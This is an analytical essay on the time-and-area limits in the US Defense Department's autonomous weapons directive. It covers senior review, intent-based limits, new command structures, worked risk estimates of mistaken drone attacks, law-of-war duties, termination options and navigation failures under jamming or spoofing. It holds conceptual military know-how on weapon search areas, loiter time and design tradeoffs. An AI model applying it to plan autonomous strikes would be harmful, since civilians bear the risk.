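There is no public figure for how many weapons have gone through senior review. In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been "required to undergo the Senior Review". Breaking Defense, which had obtained the statement, later noted that this could mean either that no proposed weapon had met the conditions for a review or that every weapon that met them had received a waiver. The deputy secretary can grant waivers in cases of urgent military need.

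Two accounts from 2022 suggest that the first explanation is closer to the truth. Kahn, in *A Refreshed Autonomous Weapons Policy Will Be Critical for U.S. Global Leadership*, wrote that nobody had developed or proposed a system that fell under the directive. She probably meant one that needed senior review, since the directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons. CSIS reported that no part of the department had even tried to get a weapon through the review. It took this as proof that the process was demanding, since it had 11 requirements and needed signatures from the country's top military officer and two under secretaries. That may be the reason, but the services also may not have needed to try, because the exemptions covered the autonomous weapons they already relied on, such as ship defenses.

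The department became less open after it reissued the directive. Human Rights Watch recorded that an official at the January 2023 briefing for civil society groups would not comment on individual weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) described repeated refusals over the following months. The one partial exception came in August 2023, when a senior defense official told the outlet, "We have started that process", and added that the details were "not unclassified". This is the best public evidence that at least one review was under way, though the official might have meant only that the new procedures were being set up.

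Congress now requires annual reports to its defense committees through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States was developing such weapons. In June, DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applied the directive. In July, Just Security knew of no reports that the military had authorized offensive, fully autonomous weapons, but it found no official statement ruling this out.

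Outsiders cannot tell whether officials have ever applied the time-and-area criterion to a real weapon or, if they have, how wide a limit they accepted.

### The objection that intent can justify almost any limit

The clause requires a weapon to stay within the time and area its commander and operator intended. A commander who intends a search of 10,000 square kilometers over 12 hours can satisfy it as easily as one who intends a search of one square kilometer over ten minutes. Critics can fairly object that this is a strange limit, since the people it restrains also choose how strict it is.

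Commanders will often have reason to set generous limits, because targets move and radar crews switch off their sets and wait. The 2023 wording adds another reason, since a drone that reaches its limit must stop if jamming prevents it from getting further input. A commander who expects jamming may therefore ask for six hours at the outset when two would otherwise be enough.

Intentions are also hard to check afterwards. If a drone destroys something 40 kilometers from the expected target and nobody wrote down the intended area, the commander can claim that the area was always that large. This is perhaps the more serious problem, but it is also the easier one to fix, because writing down the time and area before each launch would take a few minutes.

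Human Rights Watch, the directive's best-known critic, did not make this objection. It complained that neither version of the directive was clear on what counts as an "appropriate level" of human judgment "and who will determine it". It had only praise for the directive's treatment of time and area. It discussed the time and area criterion for review before formal development, but did not mention that the criterion depends on intent or that it is missing from the list used before fielding.

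The same criticism partly applies to the time-and-area clause. The clause does not specify how much time and area is too much, just as the judgment standard does not specify how much judgment is enough. The clause does at least identify whose intentions count, though it does not rank them.

The organization also disagrees more broadly with the directive's whole approach. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those that operate without "meaningful human control", and rules to keep all others under such control. It conceded that several of the directive's requirements, "if properly applied", could help keep people involved in the use of force, but thought bans were needed as well. It also wanted the department to be open about its reviews and to make clear who decides when one is necessary. Under its proposed ban, a weapon that targets people would be unacceptable even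 if confined to one square kilometer for ten minutes, so better limits on time and area would not resolve the disagreement.

### The reply that other rules also bind

US officials have long answered complaints that the human-judgment standard is vague by pointing to context. US diplomats described the standard as deliberately vague as early as 2016, according to Just Security. The argument from context applies at least as well to limits on time and area, because operating a weapon for six minutes over a market could be reckless even though six hours over open ocean may endanger nobody.

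The law of war also limits what commanders may intend. It requires them to distinguish military targets from civilians, and it forbids attacks in which the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military gain. A commander who sends a drone with crude sensors to search an area full of towns may break those rules even if the drone never leaves the area. Rules of engagement can set numerical limits on time and area, and so can the approval for a weapon that went through senior review.

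These constraints differ in strength. The commander who chooses the limits is often the first to judge whether they are lawful, using whatever information is available. Senior approval cannot restrict a weapon that is exempt from it. Rules of engagement are the most useful of the three because a higher authority writes them in advance, but the directive does not require them to address time or area, and the public rarely sees them.

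The reply shows that a commander who sets very wide limits may still be breaking some other rule, but it gives much less reason to think that anyone would find out.

Lawful limits can also become unsuitable during a mission. If the drone swarm in the Just Security example attacked the scattered tanks unlawfully, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original targets would be responsible.

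Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote in a letter to the defense secretary that the directive's procedures ensure that weapons are "geographically delimited in use". This matches the directive's aim but overstates what its text requires, since the commander may intend a very wide area.

### What a fixed cap would cost

The department could instead set fixed numerical limits, such as prohibiting any autonomous search longer than one hour or larger than 100 square kilometers. Testers would know what to test, operators could refuse an order that exceeded the limits, and investigators would not have to reconstruct anyone's intentions.

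But a single cap would not match the danger well. A warship moving at 55 kilometers an hour could be anywhere within about 9,500 square kilometers an hour after being sighted, so a search limited to 100 square kilometers would probably miss it, even if the ocean were empty and a wider search would put few civilians at risk. The same cap would let a weapon search for a full hour over 100 square kilometers of a dense city, where a million people might live.

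A fixed time cap would also rule out some weapons, or at least make them much less useful. According to CSIS, the Israeli Harpy can loiter for up to nine hours until a radar switches on. Under a one-hour cap, an enemy who knew the rule could keep the radar off for an hour and then turn it back on. Commanders might also come to treat the cap as the default instead of considering what the mission needs, as the present rule requires.

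A better compromise would be to set maximums for each weapon. The officials who approve a drone before fielding could allow it six hours and 5,000 square kilometers at sea, but 20 minutes and four square kilometers near towns. They could classify the figures so that enemies could not plan around them. The directive already allows officials to do this for weapons that need senior review, and a service could set similar figures for exempt ones. Approvals would be slower, and the officials would have to predict conditions that a commander on the spot can see. But someone other than the person launching the weapon would have set its limits in advance.

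### The 2026 targeting doctrine and the Autonomous Warfare Command

A new version of the military's joint targeting doctrine, its guidance on how forces choose and attack targets, could affect who makes these decisions. The department approved it in April 2026, and it opens the way to greater use of AI in designating targets, according to Amoussou (2026) in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*. That article relied on Bloomberg's reporting of internal documents. SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a company blog post, goes further and describes a shift from people initiating strikes to people monitoring strikes that AI initiates. That description needs some caution because the department has not released the text, according to the same post.

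Even if it is accurate, the doctrine should not change who has the authority to set time and area limits. The 2023 text requires the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to write doctrine on these weapons "in accordance with this directive", so the clause still refers to the intentions of a commander and an operator. But the way they form those intentions could change. If software proposes a target, a search area and a duration, and the commander has a few seconds to object, the commander formally sets the limits but uses very little judgment in doing so.

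The other development is the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in September 2026. It is to have "service-like authorities" and to speed up the military's adoption of drones and robots (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A memo of 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating, and its mission in that memo is mainly to build and sustain uncrewed systems (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Each service will set up a component command under it (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

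The new command therefore seems more likely to change who designs the limits than who sets them for a mission. A Senate committee's draft bill supports this view. It would give a robotics and autonomous systems command responsibility for training and doctrine, with "operational employment through other combatant commands", as quoted in Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Under that arrangement, the commander in the Pacific, for example, would still decide where a drone may search there.

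Design authority was already shifting. Williams (2026) reports in *Under new management* that Hegseth ordered the creation of a single portfolio manager for uncrewed offensive and defensive systems in July 2026. The 2023 directive makes the service secretaries, Special Operations Command and the defense agencies responsible for designing weapons that allow human judgment. It doesn't name the new manager or the new command, so an updated directive would need to settle which of them is responsible for a drone that can't stay within its boundary.

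Hegseth also wants to "fuse procurement with operations", with engineers and frontline units adapting weapons together in fast cycles. A unit that rewrites its drones' targeting software every few weeks might make a series of changes, none substantial enough to require a new review, and end up with a weapon quite unlike the one that officials approved.

Creating a new combatant command requires legislation. If Congress does not pass it, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the November memo. The division of these duties would then depend on what he chose to delegate.

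## Choosing a time and an area for a mission

The 2023 text requires time and area limits that match the intentions of the commander and operator, but it gives no method for choosing those limits. A drone with a small area and little time may never find its target, but with a larger area and more time it will come across more things that nobody checked before launch. A commander can use simple arithmetic to estimate how quickly both problems grow, but often won't have the figures needed.

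### How a commander's information ages

Suppose a scout sees a mobile missile launcher beside a farm, with no other vehicles within two kilometers. The commander decides that a strike there is lawful and worthwhile, and launches a drone. That decision is based on conditions at one place and time. The limits on time and area determine how long afterward, and how far from that place, the drone can still act on it.

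The judgment can fail because things move. The launcher may drive away, and a grain truck may park where it stood. The judgment can also fail when an object looks the same but its status has changed. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organization that promotes the law of war, gives an example in its paper for United Nations weapons talks, *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). A civilian bus carries soldiers, then returns to civilian use before the strike. The bus may have been a lawful target when the weapon was launched, but it no longer is, and a sensor would register the same bus both times.

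The value of a strike can also fall over time. ICRC (2026) points out that the military advantage of destroying identical objects depends on the wider situation. For example, destroying a launcher that threatens a port matters less once the ships there have left.

A larger area causes a different problem, because the commander may never have known anything about most of it. The scout's report on the farm may still be true an hour later, but nobody has any information about a village eight kilometers away.

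The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which the US Navy fielded in the early 1980s and has since retired, flew to the estimated position of an enemy ship. If it found nothing there, Work explains, it searched the whole area that the ship could have reached at top speed since the missile's launch. For a half-hour flight and a ship that can do 55 kilometers an hour, that area is about 2,400 square kilometers. The search area grew as the information about the ship's position aged, which is reasonable only where there is little else to hit.

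The Defense Department never fielded LOCAAS, a munition for hunting missile launchers. LOCAAS could search a larger area when its target was close, because it arrived with more fuel. Unless someone set a smaller one, the size of the search area would have depended on the length of the flight, not on how well the commander knew the ground.

### A worked example

This example and its figures are invented. A drone flies at 100 kilometers an hour for up to 30 minutes. It is searching for a missile launcher that a patrol saw 20 minutes before the search began.

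Without a boundary, the drone could reach any point within 50 kilometers of its launch site, an area of about 7,850 square kilometers. The commander draws a five-by-five-kilometer box around the place where the patrol saw the launcher. This limits the drone to 25 square kilometers, about 0.3 percent of the area it could otherwise reach.

The launcher, however, can drive at up to 40 kilometers an hour. In 20 minutes it could have gone 13 kilometers in any direction, so it could be anywhere in an area of about 560 square kilometers. If every point in that area were equally likely, the chance that the box contains the launcher would be less than 5 percent. The true chance is probably higher, because heavy vehicles keep to roads and the crew may not have moved at all. If the launcher stayed on a single straight road, the box covers five of the 27 kilometers it could have reached, or about 19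 percent. The commander can be certain that the launcher is still in the box only if the sighting is less than four minutes old.

The obvious response is a bigger box, but that exposes more civilian vehicles to the drone. A rough estimate of the danger is:

expected mistaken attacks = look-alike civilian objects per square kilometer × area searched × chance of mistaking each one

Suppose there is one civilian truck that looks like a launcher in every five square kilometers, and the drone has a 1 percent chance of mistaking each truck for its target.

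| Search | Look-alikes | Expected mistaken attacks | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 square kilometers, nothing new arrives | 5 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 25 square kilometers for two hours, four new trucks an hour | 13 | 0.13 | 12% |
| 500 square kilometers, nothing new arrives | 100 | 1 | 63% |

An area of 500 square kilometers would cover most of the places the launcher could be, but the commander would have to accept one wrong attack on average. The mission in the second row needs a drone with more endurance, and it shows that a longer mission can raise the risk even when the area stays the same size. After two hours, most of the trucks the drone has checked weren't in the area when it started.

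It is often better to get newer information. The area the launcher could be in grows with the square of the delay, so a sighting that is ten minutes old leaves 140 square kilometers to search, a quarter of the original area.

A time limit also restricts how much area a drone can search. If the drone's sensor covers a strip one kilometer wide, the drone can search 100 square kilometers an hour, or at most 50 in its 30 minutes of flight. Searching 500 square kilometers would take one drone five hours, or ten drones 30 minutes. A short time limit therefore reduces the number of civilian trucks a drone can examine, even when the permitted area is large. The area's boundary still determines where mistakes can happen.

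Old information makes the drone less likely to hit the launcher, which may have left the box. It also makes the drone more likely to hit something else, at least if the drone has a single warhead. When the launcher is in the box, the drone finds it on average after checking half of the look-alikes, and its mission ends there. When the launcher has left, the drone checks all of them. If the drone always recognizes the real launcher, the chance of a wrong attack in the small box is about 2.5 percent with the launcher present and 5 percent without it.

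### Where the estimate fails

The estimate assumes trucks are spread evenly, but they aren't. A district might average one truck per five square kilometers while a single market holds 50. A commander who uses the average for a box that contains the market will underestimate the risk about tenfold.

The error rate is also unlikely to stay at 1 percent. That figure would probably come from tests, and the rate could be higher in dust or poor light, or against a good decoy. At 5 percent, the expected number of mistakes in the small box rises from 0.05 to 0.25.

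Mistakes may not be independent either. If the five trucks are the same model and belong to the same farm, a drone that misidentifies one will probably misidentify them all. The average number of wrong attacks is still 0.05, but a swarm would then have roughly a 1 percent chance of making five wrong attacks, which is arguably worse than a 5 percent chance of making one.

The formula also assumes that the drone looks at each truck only once. A drone that circles for two hours might pass over the same five trucks eight times. If every look carried a separate 1 percent risk, the expected number of mistakes would be 0.4. The real figure is probably much lower, since the same sensor tends to classify the same truck the same way each time, but testers would have to measure it.

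Finally, the formula counts attacks, not harm. It gives an attack on an empty truck the same weight as one on a full bus, and it leaves out bystanders killed in attacks on the right target.

For these reasons the estimate is more useful for comparing options than for predicting what will happen. For example, if better software cut the error rate to 0.1 percent, the drone could search 250 square kilometers at the same risk as 25 before. Work expects AI to bring such improvements. He cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan in which misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted, and people made most of those errors. It is therefore fairer to compare the drone's errors with those soldiers would make than with perfection. But the commander still wouldn't know how many trucks are in the added 225 square kilometers, and the lower error rate would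 have to hold in the conditions of the mission.

### What the law of war requires

Under the law of war, attackers must do everything feasible to verify that their targets are military objectives, and must take feasible precautions to avoid or at least minimize civilian harm. The United States has not ratified the 1977 treaty that details these duties, but the ICRC also considers them customary law, and the directive requires everyone who uses these weapons to follow the law of war.

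These duties are hard to apply to an autonomous weapon, because its users don't know at launch which object it will attack, or exactly where and when. The ICRC concludes that users must assess every possible strike in advance, "throughout the entire area and during the whole period" of the weapon's activity, and allow for reasonably foreseeable changes. It thinks they can do this only under strict constraints. It reasons that more can change, and more drastically, when a weapon covers a larger area, operates for longer or works amid fast-moving events.

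In the worked example, this reasoning favors the small box. A reconnaissance drone could photograph all five look-alikes shortly before launch, and the commander could rule out the mission if the weapon seemed likely to misidentify one of them as a target. Nobody could check 100 trucks scattered over 500 square kilometers before the information was out of date.

The ICRC also describes a weapon that attacks a certain type of military vehicle, such as a troop carrier. It considers activating that weapon where users could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger strikes to be an indiscriminate attack, which the law forbids. The ICRC sets no numerical threshold. A commander who expects one wrong attack per mission would plainly struggle to meet this standard. It is harder to say whether an expected 0.05 wrong attacks per mission is low enough, and the answer would depend on what else the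 commander could have done to reduce that number.

The ICRC's argument also bears on the meaning of "engagement" in the directive. The ICRC holds that an attack begins when a person activates the weapon, because that is the last point at which people can make the legal assessments. Similarly, several rules in one of the treaties on mines apply from the moment somebody lays the mine. The ICRC concedes that opinions differ on when an attack begins. If the ICRC is right, the duty to take precautions covers the whole search, even if the directive is read as limiting only the final dive.

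A sensible time and area may not be enough to satisfy these duties. According to the ICRC, attackers must collect up-to-date information until launch and, where feasible, during the attack, so that they can call it off. A commander's advance instructions are not sufficient on their own, and neither is a technical feature such as a self-deactivation mechanism. The law may require the commander to use another weapon that lets a person intervene, if doing so is feasible.

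"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones, so the reason the drone is out of contact matters a lot. A commander has a much better defense if the enemy is jamming every available link than if the commander chose an unsupervised drone because it was cheaper.

Work is more permissive and would let a weapon finish an attack alone once a person has started it. His example is the CBU-105, a bomb that releases 40 small munitions over a group of vehicles. Each munition finds its own target within seconds, and supervising them all would take 40 operators. He also warns that requiring supervision in every case could push commanders back to unguided weapons, which might harm more civilians.

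Even so, Work would require anyone who authorizes such a weapon to have enough information about its performance, the target, the environment and the presence of noncombatants. He and the ICRC therefore largely agree about what a commander has to know before launch, but they disagree about how far people must be able to supervise and intervene afterwards. The CBU-105 is a good example of why supervision isn't needed over a few seconds, when little can change, but this reasoning applies less well to a drone that searches for two hours.

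### Limits that time and area leave out

A drone can stay within its assigned area and time limit and still do serious harm. International proposals therefore usually combine limits on time and area with other limits. ICRC (2022) recommended restricting the types of target, the scale of use and the situations in which forces use autonomous weapons, as well as the duration and geographical scope of use. The limits on duration, scope and scale were meant to enable human judgment and control "in relation to a specific attack".

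Governments have also moved toward such limits. The expert group at the UN talks concluded in 2023 that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A later negotiating draft, CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), added a limit on the number of engagements a weapon can undertake autonomously. The group's chair told a United Nations preparatory committee that it had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. But the review conference that November agreed only to further talks, with no firm commitment to rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). No new treaty yet requires these limits, though the ICRC argues that existing law already implies many of them.

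The directive's phrase "other relevant environmental and operational constraints" is broad enough to cover all of them, but some are much easier to build into a weapon than others.

| Constraint | Invented example | Can the drone detect a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Type of target | Missile launchers only, no supply trucks | Partly, but with the same sensor that makes the mistakes |
| Number of attacks | No more than two | Yes, by counting |
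| Civilian presence | No search while refugees are on the road | Rarely, so people must check |
| Weather and light | Stop if visibility falls below two kilometers | Often, with a suitable sensor |

A drone can stop or ask for input after a set number of attacks, but it cannot do so when refugees appear if it has no way to detect them. The commander has to either launch only if no refugees are present or set limits the drone can follow, such as a boundary that excludes the road refugees might use or a time limit that expires before a curfew lifts.

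Restricting the type of target helps because some objects change status much less than others. The ICRC wants to limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A tank is still a military objective an hour after the weapon is launched, but a requisitioned bus may not be. Objects that are military by nature are also easier to tell apart from civilian ones. The ICRC says a weapon that looks for the signature of an enemy submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship, but one that looks for utility trucks carrying soldiers could easily attack the same kind of truck carrying fleeing civilians. In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC complained that the latest UN draft had dropped this restriction.

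Even a very short time limit may not help when the targets are people, because a soldier can become a protected person within seconds by surrendering or collapsing from a wound. The ICRC doubts that a weapon could reliably distinguish someone laying down a rifle to surrender from someone preparing to fire it, and wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

The number of attacks matters partly because later strikes can have less military value than earlier ones. Suppose a swarm is allowed to destroy any radar in a valley. The first two strikes open a path for aircraft. The next six achieve little, yet each carries a risk to civilians. Under the ICRC's reading of the law, a commander may judge the strikes together if they serve a single concerted attack, such as an attack on an air-defense system. Otherwise each strike needs its own justification. A limit of two attacks would restrict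 the swarm to the strikes the commander had a reason for.

Weather and light affect the error rate. The ICRC says that users need to understand how the time of day, the weather and enemy deception could affect a weapon's sensors. A drone that detects hot engines might work well on a cold night and badly at noon, when metal roofs are also warm. If its 1 percent error rate comes from night tests, limiting its use to between 22:00 and 04:00 restricts the environment as much as the time.

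### Open sea and towns

The formula from the worked example shows how much the setting matters. If a stretch of open ocean has one civilian ship per 1,000 square kilometers that resembles the target, and a missile has a 1 percent chance of mistaking each such ship for the target, a search of 2,400 square kilometers would produce about 0.02 expected mistakes. A drone with the same error rate, searching only four square kilometers of a town with 50 look-alike vehicles per square kilometer, would produce two expected mistakes, or about 80 times as many.

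Information also goes out of date faster in a town. A ship 100 kilometers away at launch cannot reach a missile's path within half an hour, but a school can let out in five minutes. Even a correct strike does more damage in a town, because civilians live and work beside military targets. The ICRC adds that hitting critical infrastructure in a city can cause wide indirect harm. If a strike on an army truck also breaks a water main, a hospital several streets away may lose its water, even if it is outside the area where the drone may attack.

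There are usually fewer civilians at sea than on land, which helps to explain how militaries use autonomous weapons now. But a shipping lane or a fishing fleet can put dozens of civilian vessels into a search area, so a commander would be wrong to rely on the average for the whole ocean. The ICRC reports that militaries use most autonomous weapons only where civilians are absent or where measures such as barriers keep them out, and that an operator supervises almost all of them in real time. It wants a treaty to make the absence of civilians a condition of use. That would be stricter than the directive, which lets a commander send an autonomous weapon into a populated area if the weapon's approval, the rules of engagement and the law of war allow it.

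### Tanks that scatter

Just Security's case of the drone swarm and the scattered tanks involves both old information and a problem that no boundary can solve. The sighting is 20 minutes old when the brigade launches the swarm. If the flight takes another ten minutes and the tanks can drive at 40 kilometers an hour, the tanks could be anywhere in an area of about 1,260 square kilometers when the drones arrive. The brigade could enlarge the search area until it almost certainly contained all of them.

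Suppose the swarm then finds ten tanks. The operator approved a particular formation, identified by the tanks' location and the fact that they were together, and both facts are now out of date. The drones can recognize a model of tank, but that isn't enough to identify a specific target group. The ten tanks may be the ones the operator chose, tanks from another unit, or a mix of both. According to Just Security, letting the drones search for individual tanks would arguably break the chain of human judgment behind the original approval.

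Enemy tanks are military objectives wherever they are, and this stable status is why the ICRC would let autonomous weapons target them. There is therefore a fairly good legal argument that it hardly matters which enemy tanks the swarm destroys. If the commander is content for it to destroy any enemy tank in the area, there may be nothing wrong with the result. But the swarm is then choosing its own targets from a class, so it is operating as an autonomous weapon and may need senior review. The commander should also have decided this before launch, while there was still time to check whether a nearby allied unit drives the same model.

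The reply fails if the commander wanted to hit that formation because it was about to attack a bridge. Ten tanks hiding separately in the woods may no longer threaten the bridge, and a tank from another unit may never have threatened it.

A commander could set limits that preserve the original choice. For example, the drones could be allowed to attack only if they find at least six tanks within a kilometer of one another, and only within four minutes of the last confirmed sighting. Those limits would have stopped the strike in Just Security's example, but they would also give the enemy an easy defense, since tank crews could scatter whenever they heard drones.

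The CBU-105 mostly avoids this difficulty because its munitions cover at most about 15 acres and strike within seconds of release, before a column of tanks can break up. A swarm that launches 20 minutes after the sighting lacks this advantage. To be about as sure of hitting the right tanks, the brigade would need to observe them again and have an operator reselect them.

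## What happens at the limit, and how to test it

The 2023 text requires a weapon that cannot finish an engagement within its time and area limits to terminate the engagement or obtain operator input, but it does not define "terminate". It also omits a sentence from the 2012 version about weapons that lose contact. Testing can show whether a weapon is likely to stop when it should, but a realistic number of test flights can rule out only fairly frequent failures.

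### The fallback rule, step by step

Suppose the radar-hunting drone may attack in its valley until 3:00. At 2:58, with two minutes left, it detects a radar four kilometers away. At 100 kilometers an hour, it needs two minutes and 24 seconds to get there, so it is already too late to comply and would strike 24 seconds after the limit.

The clause is about completing an engagement, so the drone has to compare the time remaining with the time it needs to finish. An alarm at 3:00 would come too late, because the drone might already be diving. Similarly, for the area limit, the drone has to predict where it will strike, not just check where it is.

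If the link works, the drone can report what it has found and how far past the time limit the attack would run, and the operator can allow five more minutes or refuse. The Department of Defense requires this input "before continuing the engagement", so the drone can circle while it waits but cannot keep closing in. A fast missile cannot circle, so it would have to request input much earlier or give up the attack. The directive sets no maximum wait, so designers need to choose one, for example by making the drone end the attack if it gets no reply within 60 seconds.

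The limits depend on both the commander's and the operator's intentions, but the fallback requires only the operator's input. An operator could extend the search past the commander's deadline and still satisfy the fallback, but would probably violate the commander's orders. A unit can avoid this problem by deciding before launch how much time or area operators may add.

A drone that has no link, or that can send messages but not receive them, cannot obtain input, so it must stop. A drone that can receive but not send is a harder case, because the operator can transmit an extension without seeing the drone's sensor data or even knowing where it is. That is arguably "input", but the directive also requires controls that help operators make informed decisions and give them feedback on the weapon's status. A careful designer would make the drone reject an extension from an operator who had not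 received a recent report from it.

### What "terminate" can mean

The directive's other uses of "terminate" partly clarify its meaning. It defines an operator-supervised weapon as one whose operators can "intervene and terminate engagements" before unacceptable damage occurs, so terminating must at least mean stopping in time to prevent that damage. The department's AI principles call separately for the ability to "disengage or deactivate" systems that behave in unintended ways. This suggests that breaking off an attack is different from switching off a weapon, and the clause seems to require only the ability to break off an attack.

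A designer has several ways to end an attack, and each leaves some danger.

| Action | What the weapon needs | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
| Break off and circle | Fuel and working guidance | It is still armed and in the air |
| Return to base | A fuel reserve and a known position | It may carry a live warhead over friendly troops |
| Disarm, then land or crash | A fuze that reliably makes the warhead safe | Civilians may find the explosive, or the enemy may copy the drone |
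| Self-destruct | An empty place to explode | Blast and debris may hit people below |

Existing weapons use several of these methods. The operator of a Switchblade loitering munition can call off an attack in progress, and the munition then resumes circling. The small munitions in the CBU-105 bomb are designed to self-destruct if they find no target. US diplomats cited the 2012 clause when discussing self-destruction and self-deactivation mechanisms, so they evidently thought either could satisfy it.

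Whether a weapon has to fly home affects how long it can search. A drone with 30 minutes of fuel that flies ten kilometers to its search area uses six minutes on the way. It then has 24 minutes to search if it can crash at the end, or 18 if it has to return. A service that wants longer searches therefore has a reason to prefer drones that don't come back.

If the fuze fails to disarm the warhead and the drone lands with it still live, the drone has arguably become unexploded ordnance. The directive does not cover unexploded ordnance and has no separate rule for what happens to the warhead afterwards, but the department should still treat this as a failure of the drone's design.

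### One attack or the whole mission

How much a weapon has to stop doing at the limit also depends on what "engagement" means. Suppose an armed robot boat has four missiles and permission to attack missile craft in a certain bay for two hours. After 30 minutes, a craft it is chasing leaves the bay. The boat breaks off at the boundary, turns back, and then detects a second craft well inside the bay.

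If "engagement" means a single attack, the boat terminated the first one and may begin another. If it means the whole mission, the boat had to stop altogether when it could not finish the chase inside the bay, and it needs an operator's input before it can attack again.

The single-attack reading fits the wording better here. The senior-review criterion requires a weapon to "terminate engagements", in the plural, which suggests a weapon can have several engagements on one mission. It also seems pointless to end a lawful mission because one target escaped. But this reading is hard to reconcile with what is probably the better view, that the clause covers the search as well as the final dive.

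The two views are compatible if each engagement includes the search that leads to it. When the boat's two hours run out, it must stop searching as well as shooting, because any further engagement would exceed the time limit. If one craft crosses the boundary, the boat has to abandon only its pursuit of that craft. The distinction hardly matters once a drone with a single warhead has attacked, because its engagement and its mission end together.

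A weakness of the single-attack reading is that a boat that keeps approaching the boundary because of faulty navigation can break off and start again many times, risking a crossing with each attempt. A designer could require operator input after, say, two broken-off attacks, which would be a sensible precaution, though the clause does not require it.

### The 2012 sentence on lost communications

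The 2012 text had a separate rule for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. The Department of Defense required them to be designed so that, with "degraded or lost communications", they could attack only individual targets or specific target groups that an authorized operator had already selected.

For example, an operator selects a missile launcher, and jamming then cuts the link to the drone. The drone could still destroy that launcher. If the launcher had driven away, the drone could not select another, even an identical model parked in the same field.

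The sentence did not apply to weapons on crewed aircraft or ships, or to autonomous weapons, which could select new targets with or without a link. Even for the weapons it covered, it was probably not an absolute ban. It appeared in the list of weapons that could skip senior review, and the 2012 text required senior review for semi-autonomous weapons outside that list. On that reading, a service that wanted a drone to choose new targets after losing contact could still ask for approval.

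The 2023 text has no such sentence. The best argument that nothing changed is that the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon already has the same effect. Such a weapon must be "intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected, and the definition makes no exception for a lost link. The 2023 text also exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they have no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously. A drone designed to start choosing its own targets when the link fails has such a mode, so it needs senior review unless another exemption applies.

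That argument is mostly right, but it leaves gaps because the definition depends on what the military intends a weapon to do, while the old sentence was about how engineers built it. If a software fault makes a drone pick new targets whenever its link drops, the drone is arguably still semi-autonomous, since nobody intended this. The old sentence plainly required designers to prevent that behavior, but the 2023 text covers it only through its general requirement to minimize failures.

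"Fire and forget" missiles are another gap, because they count as semi-autonomous based on their crews' procedures. If an uncrewed aircraft fired such a missile and the link then failed, the old sentence arguably required the missile's design, not just the crew's procedures, to prevent it from attacking a different target. The sentence also gave testers the clear task of cutting the link and seeing whether the weapon chose a new target.

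There is little evidence about why the drafters deleted the sentence. Scharre does not mention the deletion in his commentary, which covers only the changes he considered most significant. Human Rights Watch does not discuss it either, although it examined other deletions closely. The drafters probably thought the definition made the sentence redundant. If so, they were right about weapons designed to choose new targets, but they gave up a useful design rule for weapons that might do so by accident.

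Another change may matter more when a link fails. The 2012 text exempted supervised autonomous weapons from senior review only if they defended crewed platforms or installations. Scharre points out that people were there to shut down a malfunctioning weapon manually. The 2023 text allows the weapon to be away from the platform or installation it defends, and extends the exemption to weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. If the people supervising a gun on a robot boat are 200 kilometers away, jamming the link leaves nobody able to stop the gun. The directive does not specify whether the gun must stop firing when it loses the link. The time-and-area clause requires it to stop only once it can no longer finish the engagement within its limits, so a short time limit would be a useful safeguard.

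### How a weapon can overrun its limits

A drone can have a timer, a boundary and a fallback that all work, and still attack in the wrong place.

**The drone's estimate of its position may be wrong.** Jamming can block the satellite signals that a drone uses to navigate. The drone then has to estimate its position from its own movements, and small errors add up. Suppose the drone could be up to 500 meters from its estimated position, in any direction. To be sure of staying in a box of five by five kilometers, it has to keep its estimated position at least 500 meters from every edge. That leaves a box of four by four kilometers, so the safe area shrinks from 25 square kilometers to 16.

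The next table assumes, for illustration, that the possible error grows by 50 meters a minute after the satellite signal disappears.

| Minutes without satellite signal | Possible error | Safe part of the box |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 m | 25 sq km |
| 10 | 500 m | 16 sq km |
| 20 | 1,000 m | 9 sq km |
| 30 | 1,500 m | 4 sq km |
| 50 | 2,500 m | None |

After 50 minutes the drone could be outside the box even if its computer places it at the exact center, so it should stop. The same error matters much more in a small box. With an error of 500 meters, no part of a one-square-kilometer box is safe.

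This margin works only if the drone can estimate how large its position error might be. An enemy can also transmit false satellite signals, known as spoofing, which may cause the drone to calculate a precise position that is several kilometers off. To detect this, the drone needs a second source of position data, such as a camera that compares the ground with a map. A drone that stops because it has lost its position has fewer safe ways to end its mission, because it may not find its way home and can't determine what is below it if it self-destructs.

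**Someone may enter the wrong limit.** Suppose a boundary lies at 34 degrees 30 minutes north, or 34.5 degrees, but an operator types 34.30. The boundary is now about 22 kilometers too far south. Entering local time where the software expects universal time could move the deadline by several hours. The drone will then stay within its programmed limits and still violate the clause, because those limits aren't the intended ones. Software can catch some of these mistakes, for example by drawing the box on a map, prompting a second person to confirm it and rejecting a box that doesn't contain the target's last known position.

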